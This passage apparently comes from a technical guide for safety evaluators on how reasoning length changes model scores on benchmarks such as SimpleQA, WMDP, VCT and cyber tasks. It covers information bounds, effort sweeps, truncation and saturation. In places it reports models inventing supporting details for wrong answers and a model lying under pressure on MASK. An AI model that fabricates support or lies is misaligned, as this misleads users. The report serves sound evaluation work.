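Accuracy rarely rose much with longer reasoning. o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at high effort as at low, and its accuracy hardly changed on any of the sets. Claude Sonnet 4 gained less than two points while its reasoning nearly tripled in length. GPT-5 gained 3 to 5 points on FRAMES between low and medium effort, but nothing more at high effort, although its token use more than doubled. Gemini 2.5 improved by over six points on SimpleQA between 256 and 1,024 tokens, largely because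 the smallest budgets stopped it before it finished reasoning.

Wrong answers often became more common with longer reasoning. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong rose by over 15 points as its reasoning grew from about 300 to 3,300 tokens. GPT-5's share rose by 9 points and gpt-oss-20b's by 25. Most of the increase came from models answering questions they had previously skipped. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new wrong answers on SimpleQA were to questions it had not attempted at low effort.

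Grok-3 mini gave fewer wrong answers on SimpleQA at high reasoning effort, but in 93.1% of the cases where a wrong answer disappeared, the model abstained instead of answering correctly. Both when wrong answers rose and when they fell, longer reasoning mostly changed whether the model attempted an answer.

Zhao and colleagues also read the reasoning of gpt-oss-20b and found signs of confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes. Asked about an award, the model first wrote that the year was "maybe" 2005, then invented supporting details, and finally expressed fair confidence in a wrong date. In a sample of wrong answers on SimpleQA, the final answer first appeared 45.7% of the way through the reasoning at low effort and 17.2% of the way through at high effort. The earlier position in a longer text fits a pattern of settling on an answer and then defending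 it, though it doesn't prove that the model stopped looking for alternatives.

On a hazardous-knowledge benchmark, how much longer reasoning changes a model's willingness to answer depends on the instructions. An "I don't know" scores zero on a WMDP question, while a blind guess scores 25% on average. If longer reasoning leads a model to guess on 8% of questions that it used to skip, its score rises by about two points without any new knowledge. Most evaluators ask for an answer every time, which removes much of this effect. Zhao and colleagues did the same when they tested four models on SimpleQA. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy still stayed nearly flat for GPT-5 and o3-mini, and it fluctuated for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-8B.

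### Thinking at all and thinking for longer

Most of these flat results compare a moderate amount of reasoning with a larger amount, whereas the large gains that Gekhman and colleagues and Ma and Hewitt found came from switching reasoning on, so the two sets of results don't necessarily conflict. In an appendix, Zhao and colleagues compare six models with thinking off (or, for GPT-5, at "minimal" effort) and with a small amount of thinking. The table gives their accuracy figures and the share of attempted answers that were right, calculated here from their data.

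| Model | SimpleQA accuracy, off → on | Right when attempted | FRAMES accuracy, off → on | Right when attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | 45% → 74% | 14.6% → 64.9% | 58% → 81% |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | 15% → 35% | 22.0% → 47.1% | 26% → 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | 30% → 32% | 16.9% → 32.8% | 40% → 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | 38% → 36% | 50.4% → 52.8% | 55% → 59% |
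| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | 5% → 10% | 8.3% → 17.0% | 11% → 31% |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | 8% → 9% | 8.6% → 18.3% | 19% → 35% |

GPT-5 gained the most, and its attempted answers became much more reliable, so its improvement didn't come only from attempting more questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on SimpleQA nearly doubled, but it also attempted about 71% of the questions instead of 42%, and its attempts were hardly more reliable than before. The two Qwen3 models gained nothing on SimpleQA but about nine points on FRAMES, where they could combine facts.

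On questions that need one stored fact, a few hundred tokens may provide most of the benefit of reasoning. An evaluator who can test only two settings will so probably learn more from comparing thinking off with a moderate level than from comparing medium with high. A safety test still needs the highest level, because scores that stayed flat on average in these studies could still rise for a new model or a harder type of question.

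### The information bound

Zhao and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the flat results. They consider facts that no one can work out from the question, such as a little-known person's birthday. The question is c, and the correct answer, A, is one of m possible answers. Someone who sees only the question has no reason to prefer any of them. For a birthday, m is about 365.

The argument then follows the route by which information about A could reach the final answer. Training may put some information about A into the model, p̂. The model produces text T, which includes any reasoning and any repeated attempts. Software or the model itself then takes a final answer R from that text. If the model has no search tool and its weights stay fixed, everything in R comes through this chain:

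A → p̂ → T → R

Mutual information, written I(A; X), measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about A. One bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely answers. A standard theorem, the data processing inequality, states that a step in such a chain can lose information about A but can't add any:

I(A; R | c) ≤ I(A; T | c) ≤ I(A; p̂ | c)

The final answer therefore can't carry more information about the birthday than the trained model already holds. Longer reasoning changes T and leaves the right-hand term alone. A second theorem, Fano's inequality, turns this limit into a minimum error rate:

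Pr(R ≠ A | c) ≥ 1 − [I(A; p̂ | c) + log 2] / log m

In base 2, log 2 is one bit and log 365 is about 8.5 bits. If training taught the model nothing about the birthday, its error rate must be at least 1 − 1/8.5, or about 88%, however long it reasons. The bound is loose, since a blind guess would be wrong 99.7% of the time, but it still rules out a good score. If the model had four bits of information about the answer, the minimum error rate would fall to about 41%.

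The bound limits accuracy but doesn't predict how often a model will answer wrongly, because the model can abstain. If a model can't become more accurate and longer reasoning makes it answer more questions, it must give more wrong answers. Zhao and colleagues observed in their experiments that models answered more questions with longer reasoning, but did not derive this from the theory.

### Where the bound stops applying

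The bound is much weaker for multiple-choice questions. With four options, log m is two bits, so the bound gives a minimum error rate of 50% for a model that knows nothing and zero for a model that holds one bit, which is enough to rule out two of four equally likely options. The options may also contain clues to the answer. If three of them have the wrong units, for instance, the assumption that the question favours no answer fails.

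The comparison to recalling a birthday fails more completely for questions that a test-taker can work out. In the example of the gel with the invisible ladder, a test-taker can infer the answer from the description and some general knowledge of the method. Little about the answer is arbitrary in the way a birthday is, so the model mainly has to connect the facts. A SimpleQA result is therefore a poor guide to troubleshooting tests such as VCT, MBCT and HPCT. FRAMES is a better comparison, although its questions require combining encyclopedia facts rather than diagnosing experiments.

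The theorem also doesn't limit retrieval, because I(A; p̂ | c) covers everything the model has stored about the answer, even what it can't produce in one step. If the model has stored a fact but fails to recall it, the bound allows accuracy to rise to 100%, so Gekhman and Calderon's findings are compatible with the theorem. Zhao and colleagues accept this and distinguish an information-limited case, in which the model lacks the fact, from a compute-limited case, in which it has enough information but hasn't fully used it.

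A test of GPT-5 mini on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, a set of hard research questions, illustrates the distinction. With a search tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut wrong answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same despite nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and wrong answers rose by more than 10 percentage points. The test clearly shows that reasoning helps when a model can bring in new information. It is weaker evidence about whether reasoning helps a model recall facts already in its weights, because the tool changed both what information was available and how the model used it.

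### Whether early gains only reflect more varied answers

Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Thinking More always Help?* that even a real rise in accuracy can be misleading. They extended the reasoning of three small open-weight models on mathematics problems by adding "Wait" whenever a model tried to stop. On a set of school problems, the smallest model's accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as its average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens.

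To explain the rise and fall, they treat the model's answers as a bell curve with centre μ_π and variance σ_π². The reward for an answer is another bell curve, centred on the correct value μ_r with variance σ_r². The average reward is

1/√(2π(σ_r² + σ_π²)) · exp(−(μ_r − μ_π)² / (2(σ_r² + σ_π²))).

If the model's typical answer is far from the correct value, spreading the answers out makes some of them land near that value. The average reward is highest when σ_r² + σ_π² equals the squared distance between the typical answer and the correct value, and more spread after that lowers it. Ghosal and colleagues call the early gain an illusion because the typical answer never gets closer to the correct value.

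Their measurements partly support this. On the school problems, the entropy of the smallest model's final answers, a measure of how varied they are, rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens. But variety and accuracy rising together doesn't show that one caused the other. Extra reasoning could correct some answers while making others less stable.

The explanation also fits four-option questions poorly. If longer reasoning only moved some answers at random to any of the four options, the average score would move towards 25%, so a model that began at 70% would get worse. Variety could help if it made the model switch between two plausible options on questions where its first choice was usually wrong, but only if it left most of its correct answers unchanged.

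Calderon and colleagues tested the idea on factual recall. In models trained to reason, repeated answers to the same question were more consistently correct with thinking on, which is the opposite of what the idea predicts. The pass@k gains in *Thinking to Recall* are more open to the objection, because varied answers make at least one success in 100 attempts more likely, but single-attempt accuracy also rose in that paper.

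The variance argument is most useful as a warning about method. Forcing a small model to continue after it has tried to stop is different from selecting a higher effort level that the developer trained a model to use. An evaluator who extends reasoning by appending "Wait" should expect the score to fall at some point, and shouldn't treat that fall as evidence of how a large model would score at its own maximum effort.

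### Why cyber tasks keep improving

Results are very different on agentic cyber tasks, in which the model runs commands on a practice computer system, reads the results and tries again. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes a study with Irregular, a security testing company, that gave models up to 50 million tokens per attempt. For about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate increased roughly with the logarithm of the tokens used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points.

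Models released since November 2025 made better use of large token budgets than older ones. AISI points out that a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million, which could change a safety decision. Runs at the higher limit cost about $10 each on average. AISI cautions that its samples were too small to give precise success rates and that the result may not hold outside cyber security.

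In a later test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance on simulated networks was still improving at 100 million tokens. But AISI reports elsewhere that, on its suite of narrower tasks, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved nearly all of the longest ones even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, so a larger budget could raise scores there only a little.

The information bound doesn't apply to tasks in which the model runs commands on a computer, because each command can return something the model did not know, such as which program is running. A failed attempt also shows that an approach doesn't work, so more tokens give the model more chances to learn from the system. A fixed question about cyber security provides no such feedback, so AISI's result is not a reason to expect scores on WMDP's cyber questions to keep rising for millions of tokens.

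Feedback matters outside cyber security as well. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of 11.9 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, when they raised the total budget from 64,000 to 5 million tokens. They had removed the multiple-choice questions and gave the models no tools, but each model could submit up to 999 answers and got credit if any was correct, so the gain can't be attributed to longer reasoning alone.

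In half of the runs, the researchers also told the model whether each answer was right. Scores rose by 15.5 points with this feedback and 8.3 points without it. Telling the model that an answer is wrong gives it new information, and on a four-option question, ruling out three options this way would reveal the correct one. The gains also varied widely between models. On HealthBench, going from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points. An evaluator who plans to accept one answer per question shouldn't expect the gain seen on Humanity's Last Exam.

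### Estimating the gain in advance

An evaluator can roughly forecast how longer reasoning will change a benchmark score by sorting the questions into those the model can answer immediately, those whose answers it could derive by reasoning, and those it can't answer either way. The following example uses two sets of four-option questions. It assumes that the model answers every question, guesses at random when it has no answer, and solves 80% of the derivable questions when it can reason.

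| | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Known immediately | 60% | 75% |
| Derivable | 20% | 5% |
| Unknown | 20% | 20% |
| Score without reasoning | 70% | 81.25% |
| Score with reasoning | 82% | 84.25% |

Without reasoning, the model scores 60% on set A from what it knows and another 10% from guessing on the remaining 40%. With reasoning, it solves another 16% of the questions and guesses on the remaining 24%, which gives 60 + 16 + 6 = 82%. On set B, its score with reasoning is 75 + 4 + 5.25 = 84.25%. The gain on each set is the derivable share, times the share of those questions that reasoning solves, times the probability that a guess would have been wrong. That probability is 0.75 here because the model already guessed a quarter of those questions correctly.

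The same model gains 12 points on one set and 3 on Set B. Its score on Set B starts close to the 81.6% that GPT-4 scored on WMDP's biology questions in 2024. A small gain from such a high starting score is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help the model with biology, since there may have been few questions left on which it could help.

The forecast scores are lower if reasoning also introduces errors. If the model settles on a wrong answer whenever a derivation fails, instead of guessing, the scores fall slightly to 81% and 84%. If it also abandons some answers it knew, set B loses more because the model knew more of the answers in that set. Starting from the figures in the table, losing 4% of known answers would cancel set B's gain and leave set A with a gain of 9.6 points.

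Better recall has the opposite effect. Suppose the model has stored half of the facts behind the "unknown" questions and reasoning recovers half of those, a share within the range Calderon and colleagues found. Scores on both sets would rise another 3.75 points, to 85.75% and 88%. On set B, recall would then matter more than derivation. The real gain on a four-option test may be smaller, because seeing the options already helps a model recognise the answer.

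An evaluator can estimate the shares cheaply. If the model answers every question and its guesses are random, the share it knows immediately is (score − 25%) / 75%, or 60% for a score of 70%. A subject expert can then read a sample of the missed questions and estimate how many someone could work out from the question and general knowledge of the field. The evaluator can test that estimate by running the sample once with a moderate amount of reasoning before paying for the full benchmark.

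Longer reasoning should raise scores only a little on WMDP's biology questions if the model already does well on them, and somewhat more on the cyber questions that include code to analyse. It should help more on VCT, MBCT and HPCT, provided the model knows the basic facts, because these tests involve troubleshooting and a random guess earns almost nothing. The effect on WCB is the hardest to predict, because reasoning may help the model recall a rare fact it otherwise couldn't, or may lead it to invent support for a wrong answer.

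## Running the same benchmark at several reasoning levels

An evaluator can check a forecast of how reasoning will affect a score by running the benchmark at each reasoning level the model offers and keeping everything else the same. This procedure is called an effort sweep, and it shows how much the score depends on the reasoning level. It can also show that a low score came from a token limit rather than a lack of knowledge.

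### What to keep the same

Developers sometimes update a model without renaming it, so the name isn't enough to identify the version. In its safety documentation for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI notes that its scores for earlier models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the scores it published at launch. An evaluator should use a dated version if the provider offers one, and run all the levels within a few days of each other. Comparing a new high-effort run with a low-effort score from last year's report would mix the effect of reasoning with the effect of any updates.

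The question set can also change between reports. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists a VCT score of 60% for the earlier Grok 4, but the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists 55% for the same model. xAI doesn't explain the difference. The older card covers only text questions and the newer one doesn't mention that restriction, so the newer score may include questions with images. If so, the choice of questions changed the score by five percentage points, which is more than reasoning adds in many of the comparisons below.

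The prompt and scorer should stay the same at every reasoning level. WMDP's original scoring method can't be used with thinking on, so the model should write out its answers with thinking off as well. Some providers fix the temperature when thinking is on, in which case the evaluator should use the same temperature with thinking off if the interface allows it.

The evaluator should check that the thinking switch actually turns reasoning on and off. With thinking off, a model may write its reasoning in the visible answer instead, so the evaluator should count those tokens too. A model may also skip reasoning with thinking on. *Instruction-Tuning Large Language Models with Medical Classification Data Improves ICD Coding* (2025) reports that Qwen3 models stopped using the thinking process, even in thinking mode, after further training to assign standard codes to German tumour diagnoses.

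A model with thinking turned off may also be an unfairly weak baseline. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025) found that Qwen3 models in non-thinking mode were clearly less accurate on questions with numerical answers than the previous generation, Qwen2.5. It suggests that training one model for both modes may have weakened the non-thinking mode. The difference between scores with thinking on and off still shows users the effect of the switch, but part of it may come from that weakening. If a model has no off mode, the sweep has to start from its lowest reasoning level.

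### What to record

For each level, the evaluator should record:

- accuracy over all the questions, including any the model didn't finish
- the reasoning tokens the model used, as a mean, a median and a maximum
- the number of truncated answers
- the number of refusals, which can change with effort
- the cost and time of the run.

Time can limit a sweep more than money does. In the tumour-coding experiments, Qwen3 took 7.9 to 37 seconds per question in thinking mode, more than 100 times as long as without it, so the researchers ran that mode on only 10% of their test data. An evaluator who has time to run only a sample at high effort should compare the results with low-effort results on the same questions. Otherwise, a difference in question difficulty could be mistaken for an effect of reasoning.

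### Reading the curve

The table below shows an invented sweep on a benchmark of 200 multiple-response questions. It assumes a price of $10 per million tokens, 50 tokens for each visible answer, and a token ceiling of 64,000. It leaves out the cost of reading the questions.

| Level | Accuracy | Mean reasoning tokens | Truncated | Refused | Cost of one run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off | 34% | 0 | 0 | 2 | $0.10 |
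| Low | 43% | 1,000 | 0 | 2 | $2.10 |
| Medium | 47% | 4,000 | 0 | 2 | $8.10 |
| High | 48% | 12,000 | 0 | 2 | $24.10 |
| Max | 45% | 30,000 | 16 | 2 | $60.10 |

The evaluator should plot accuracy against the number of reasoning tokens the model used, because the levels' names don't show how far apart they are. A logarithmic scale works well, since each step up tends to multiply the number of tokens. Zero can't appear on such a scale, so the score with thinking off needs its own mark, such as a horizontal line.

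In this example, going from low to medium quadruples the tokens and adds four points, while going from medium to high triples them and adds one. That looks like the start of a plateau, where more reasoning brings no real gain. At max, 16 answers hit the token ceiling, which may explain why the score falls there, rather than too much reasoning doing harm. If the evaluator reruns those 16 questions with a ceiling of 128,000 tokens and the model gets six of them right, the number of correct answers rises from 90 to 96, the score rises to 48%, and the fall disappears.

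A benchmark that is too easy can also cause a plateau. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 at four reasoning levels, from none to high, on logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others. Each problem had two equivalent versions, with 200 pairs at each length. Moving from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy on the original versions by 20.6 points.

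GPT-5.4 stayed nearly perfect on average at both medium and high effort up to a problem length of 1,024, so a test that ended there would have given no reason to prefer high effort. On a separate set of problems of length 2,048, it scored 94.0% at high effort on the original versions and 65.0% on the equivalent ones, without any truncation. The earlier plateau therefore showed that the shorter problems were too easy to separate medium from high effort, not that GPT-5.4 had reached its limit.

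Low effort also did less well on the longer problems. At a length of 1,024, the consistency between its answers to the two versions fell to 78.0%. An average over all lengths would hide some of this drop, so it helps to plot easy and hard questions separately. On VCT, for example, an evaluator could group the questions by how often human experts got them right.

Before calling a flat stretch a plateau, the evaluator should also check that the model used more tokens at the higher level. If "high" uses about as many tokens as "medium" on a particular benchmark, the two runs are nearly repeats, and comparing their scores gives little evidence about whether longer reasoning would help.

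### When a limit cuts the model off

A model that runs out of reasoning tokens can look as if it doesn't know the answer. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason for Gemini 2.5's low SimpleQA scores at a thinking budget of 256 tokens. Accuracy was over six points higher at 1,024 tokens and did not improve further at 2,048.

The gains were larger on FRAMES, where questions take more steps. An evaluator who had tested only at 256 tokens could have concluded that the models didn't know the missing facts. The prompt also allowed "I don't know" as an answer, so a model that hadn't finished reasoning could have appeared not to know the answer.

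A token ceiling that is too low is easier to detect than a thinking budget that is too low, because the ceiling often cuts the model off before it answers. When a thinking budget runs out, the model may still answer from incomplete reasoning, and any resulting error looks like an ordinary wrong answer.

Most interfaces return a code with each response showing why it ended. The evaluator should count the responses that ended at the length limit and check the rest for missing answers. A histogram of response lengths also helps, because truncated responses cluster at that limit.

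An evaluator can detect a budget that is too small by counting the responses that used nearly all of it. A budget of 1,024 tokens is probably not a constraint if the model typically uses 400 and rarely goes above 800. If many responses use 1,000 or more, the evaluator should double the budget and run those questions again. The budget is large enough once doubling it changes neither the typical length nor the score.

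On a four-option test, a response cut off before it gives an answer lowers the score more than a blind guess does, because a guess is sometimes right. If truncation affects 10% of the questions, and the model would have got 70% of those right, the score falls by seven percentage points.

Scoring finished answers separately shows how much truncation lowers accuracy. In one set of results with a 24,000-token budget, *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports overall accuracy of 87.0% on the original problems and 79.1% on the equivalent versions. Among finished answers, accuracy was 100.0% and 99.6%. These figures imply that the model failed to finish about 13% of the original problems and about 21% of the equivalent ones, and that these unfinished answers account for nearly all of its lost marks.

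Scoring only the finished answers can overstate the model's accuracy, because harder questions usually need longer reasoning and are more likely to hit the limit. In the invented sweep, the model got 90 of its 184 finished answers right at max (48.9%), but only six of the 16 truncated questions when rerun with a higher limit. The evaluator can instead report a range, from 45% if every truncated answer counts as wrong to 53% if every one counts as right. A rerun with a higher limit shows where in that range the score falls.

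A model may not finish its responses even with a high token limit. *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), a study of training methods, tested a version of the small model Qwen3-4B trained with a method called Intuitor. In thinking mode, many of its responses exceeded the limit even after the researchers raised it to 38,000 tokens. Its average score on seven mathematics sets was 11.3 points below that of the original Qwen3-4B.

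Accuracy fell from 75.8% to 52.9% on the 2024 problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, but only from 79.8% to 78.1% on the more varied MATH-500 set. The study attributes the sharp drop on AIME to overlong responses, though the extra training may have done other damage too. A limit on response length that is high enough for one model or benchmark can be too low for another.

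### Models that choose how long to think

When a model sets its own reasoning length, two runs at the same effort level may use different amounts of reasoning, and the model may skip reasoning on some questions. If it reasons on 40% of the questions and gains 10 points on those, its overall score rises by only four points. The report should therefore give the share of questions on which the model used no reasoning tokens. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether reasoning had little effect or the model rarely used it.

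Small changes in wording can also change the length of a model's reasoning. On the logic problems, GPT-5.4 used fewer reasoning tokens on the equivalent versions than on the originals at low and medium effort, but more at high effort. An evaluator who changes the prompt halfway through a sweep may therefore also change the amount of reasoning.

To see whether longer reasoning improves accuracy, the evaluator should compare answers to the same question at different reasoning levels. Sorting the answers from a single run by length and comparing their accuracy is usually misleading, because the model reasons longest about the questions that are hardest for it. If a model gets 80% of its short answers right and 40% of its long ones, the difference may come entirely from the questions.

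When a model sets its own reasoning length, that length is also a poor guide to how much the reasoning helps. *OptimalThinkingBench* found that models used very different numbers of thinking tokens across subject areas, but had similar accuracy. The extra thinking had no statistically significant correlation with the gain in accuracy over non-thinking mode, though with so few subject areas, the analysis could have missed a moderate correlation.

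For a model like this, the evaluator can run the benchmark with thinking off, if that is available, and then at each effort level, and plot how many tokens the model used. The token limit has to allow for the longest answers, which may be many times the average length.

### Paired results on weapons-relevant benchmarks

Published comparisons of one model at different reasoning levels on a weapons-relevant benchmark are hard to find. Anthropic's system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model with an extended thinking mode, contains two, but neither gives a simple pair of scores.

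| Model and date | Benchmark | Settings compared | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | ProtocolQA | Several thinking lengths | Given as a chart | Improved |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | FigQA, SeqQA, Cloning Scenarios | Several thinking lengths | Given as a chart | No improvement |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 33 expert-written questions on biological weapons | Thinking mode, as judged by graders | Better than experts on 17 of 33; no separate score for each mode | Thinking often did not seem to help |

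The improvement on ProtocolQA fits the expectation that reasoning helps with troubleshooting. FigQA depends on reading an image correctly, and longer reasoning may not help a model that has misread a graph. The flat results on SeqQA and Cloning Scenarios are more surprising because both require reasoning. They may be flat because Anthropic gave the model no search or bioinformatics tools. Language models struggle to handle long DNA sequences without software, and longer reasoning gives them more chances to miscopy a letter.

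The 33 questions are closer to the danger these tests are meant to measure, but the evidence from them is weaker. Outside experts graded the answers by hand, which Anthropic warns caused some variability. Because the finding about thinking mode is the graders' impression and each question is worth about three percentage points, a modest gain from thinking could easily have gone unnoticed.

Both results also come from one model released in early 2025, and developers have since trained models to make much more use of reasoning. The results are a reason not to assume that longer reasoning always raises hazard scores, but they provide little evidence about how much it would raise the scores of a model released in late 2026.

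xAI's model cards look like a good source of paired results but don't contain any for hazardous knowledge. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) and the Grok 4.1 card both cover models with two modes. xAI reports both modes for tests of refusals and honesty, but only the reasoning mode for WMDP and VCT. The Grok 4.20 card compares a single-agent mode with a multi-agent mode on some tests and gives hazard scores for the single-agent mode alone. In SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, published under the company's new name in August 2026, every hazard score is at high effort.

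| Model | Setting for hazard scores | WMDP biology | WMDP chemistry | WMDP cyber | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | Reasoning on | 85.2% | 77.5% | 81.4% | 54.5% (text only) |
| Grok 4.1 | Thinking | 87% | 84% | 84% | 61% (text only) |
| Grok 4.20 | Single-agent | 91% | 90% | 91% | 54% |
| Grok 4.6 | High effort | 90.0% | 85.3% | 90.1% | 67.4% |

Reporting WMDP scores only with reasoning on is sensible for a safety test, but it leaves the effect of reasoning unknown. The mode made a difference on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure, where Grok 4 Fast gave dishonest answers 47% of the time with reasoning and 63% without it. Running WMDP with reasoning off takes only a few tokens per question, so a developer could add those scores for very little money.

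Outside evaluators also often test only one reasoning level. SecureBio ran its question sets on the GPT-5.5 checkpoint only at xhigh, so the results don't show how the checkpoint would have scored at a lower level.

Open-weight models with a thinking switch would be the easiest way to fill the gap, because anyone with suitable hardware can run them and the weights never change. No one seems to have published a comparison of Qwen3's WMDP scores with thinking on and off. Such a comparison would probably take a few days, and it would be more informative about hazardous knowledge than any of the general-knowledge comparisons now available.

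### Why scores from different models don't fill the gap

Comparing a reasoning model with an older model that doesn't reason can't replace testing the same model with reasoning on and off, because the two models' training also differs. *From KMMLU-Redux to KMMLU-Pro* (2025), which tests models on Korean professional licence exams, compares thinking on and off for Qwen3, EXAONE 4.0 and Claude 3.7. It leaves out comparisons between OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its o-series reasoning models because OpenAI hasn't said whether they share an architecture.

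Scores can differ a lot between models even when the effort label is the same. SpaceXAI reports results for Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6, both at high effort. Grok 4.6 scored higher on SpaceXAI's selection of practical LAB-Bench questions (80.7% against 71.1%) and on the cyber part of WMDP (90.1% against 83.2%), but lower on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA (79.6% against 87.0%). If only one of them had been a reasoning model, a reader might have attributed these differences to reasoning.

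Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, and it scored about the same on VCT as Claude 3.5 Sonnet (new), which had no such mode. This comparison doesn't show whether extended thinking helps with virology. With thinking off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet might have scored lower than its predecessor, or it might have scored the same as it did with thinking on. Only a run with thinking off would distinguish these possibilities.

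### Substitutes from other subjects

Paired results from subjects unrelated to weapons give a rough idea of what a sweep might find. The table includes the logic problems, the tumour-coding study and two others. *ActuBench* (2026) tests models on difficult multiple-choice questions for actuaries, who calculate insurance and pension risks. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) ran Qwen3-32B in both modes on 2,417 examples of a reasoning task.

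| Substitute task (not hazardous knowledge) | Model | Settings | Scores | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic problems, 2026 | GPT-5.4 | None and low | Not given here as a pair | +20.6 points |
| Actuarial multiple choice, 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard and thinking | 85% and 98% | +13 points |
| Actuarial multiple choice, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Standard and thinking | Not given here as a pair | −2 points |
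| Actuarial multiple choice, 2026 | Six models, on average | Standard and thinking | Not given here as a pair | About +3.5 points |
| Exact matches on a reasoning task, 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Non-thinking and thinking | 96.1% and 97.6% | +1.5 points |
| Coding of tumour diagnoses, 2025 | Several Qwen3 models | Non-thinking and thinking | Varied by model | No gain, often a loss |

The actuarial questions are probably the closest to WMDP in form, since they are multiple-choice questions on a specialist subject, but they differ in content because actuarial work involves a lot of calculation. The average gain of about 3.5 points also depends heavily on Claude Opus 4.6. The other five pairs gained only about 1.6 points on average. Using the 3.5-point average to predict the effect on a new model could give an error of ten points.

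Thinking raised the cost of the actuarial test about 2.5 times on average, and about 4.7 times for Claude Opus 4.6. A gain of a few points may not be worth the extra cost to a business. But models with thinking on had five of the top six scores, which supports turning thinking on in a safety test.

Assigning a tumour code is more like recall than troubleshooting, because it depends largely on knowing a fixed list of codes. With thinking enabled, Qwen3 models produced slightly more partly correct codes but no more fully correct ones, which suggests that reasoning brought them closer to the right entry without supplying the exact code. Getting closer could be enough to choose the right answer on a single-select test like WMDP, but VCT gives no credit for a partly correct selection.

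In a comparison of Qwen3 models, *OptimalThinkingBench* found only limited evidence that thinking significantly harmed accuracy for most types of answer. Zhao and colleagues found large differences between models on factual questions. Together, these results support testing each new model instead of applying a standard correction for reasoning, but they don't show how much reasoning changes scores on hazardous biology.

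### Saturation

A sweep across reasoning levels can detect an effect only if the score has room to change. Grok 4.20 scored 91% on the biology part of WMDP and 54% on VCT. If a model got those scores with thinking off, and reasoning then let it solve a quarter of the questions it didn't know the answer to, its score would rise by about 2 points on WMDP and about 12 on VCT.

On WMDP, a score of 91% implies that the model knows about 88% of the answers and guesses on the other 12%, getting a quarter of those right. Solving a quarter of the unknown questions adds 12% × 0.25 × 0.75, or about 2.3 points. On VCT, where guessing earns almost nothing, the model fails on 46% of the questions, and solving a quarter of them adds 11.5 points, about five times as much for the same improvement in ability.

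Reasoning may have even less room to raise WMDP scores, because some of the remaining questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers in the key. If a third of the unknown questions are faulty, reasoning adds only 1.5 points.

Thinking raised Qwen3-32B's exact matches on the reasoning task by only 1.5 points. *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning* attributes the small gain to the model's already high score. But errors fell from 3.9% to 2.4%, a reduction of more than a third. Near the top of a benchmark, evaluators should report the change in errors as well as the change in score, because a small gain in score can mean a large proportional drop in errors.

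Developers also use "saturated" more loosely. Anthropic had set its threshold at human-level performance on all four of its LAB-Bench subsets. It called them saturated for the purpose of setting Claude 3.7 Sonnet's safety level, and stopped treating them as a valid way to rule out danger. Scores on such a benchmark can still have plenty of room to rise, so it may still be useful for comparing reasoning levels.

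The best remedy is to run the sweep on a harder benchmark. Current models have more room to improve on VCT, MBCT, HPCT and WCB than on WMDP. Even Grok 4.6, which scored 67.4% on VCT, missed nearly a third of the questions.

An evaluator who has only WMDP can compare the answers question by question and count how many changed from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. On 1,000 questions, a gain of one point could mean that 10 answers improved and none got worse, or that 60 improved and 50 got worse. In the second case, reasoning may have changed many answers with little effect on the score, but some answers also change between two runs at the same level. A repeat run with thinking off shows how many changes to expect from chance.

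An evaluator can save money by running the higher reasoning levels only on the questions the model missed with thinking off, but this biases the result. The model would get a few of those questions right on a second attempt even without reasoning. The shortened test also leaves out questions that the model got right without reasoning but would get wrong with it. Both problems make reasoning look more helpful than it is, so the evaluator should run the full set at every level whenever the budget allows.

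## Answer format, repeated attempts, tools and serving

An effort sweep measures the effect of reasoning only if everything else stays the same. The answer format, the number of attempts counted, the prompt, the model's tools and the company that hosts the model can each change a score as much as reasoning does. If one of them changes between two runs, an evaluator can easily mistake its effect for that of reasoning.

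### Answer format

VCT provides the clearest example. When OpenAI released its reasoning model o3 in April 2025, it ran VCT in single-select form, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later tested both models in the multiple-response form it recommends, and o3 scored nine points higher than o1. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes the case as part of a review of three developers' reports.

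| VCT format | o1 | o3 | Average expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-select, run by OpenAI | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Multiple-response, run by SecureBio | 35% | 44% | 22.1% |

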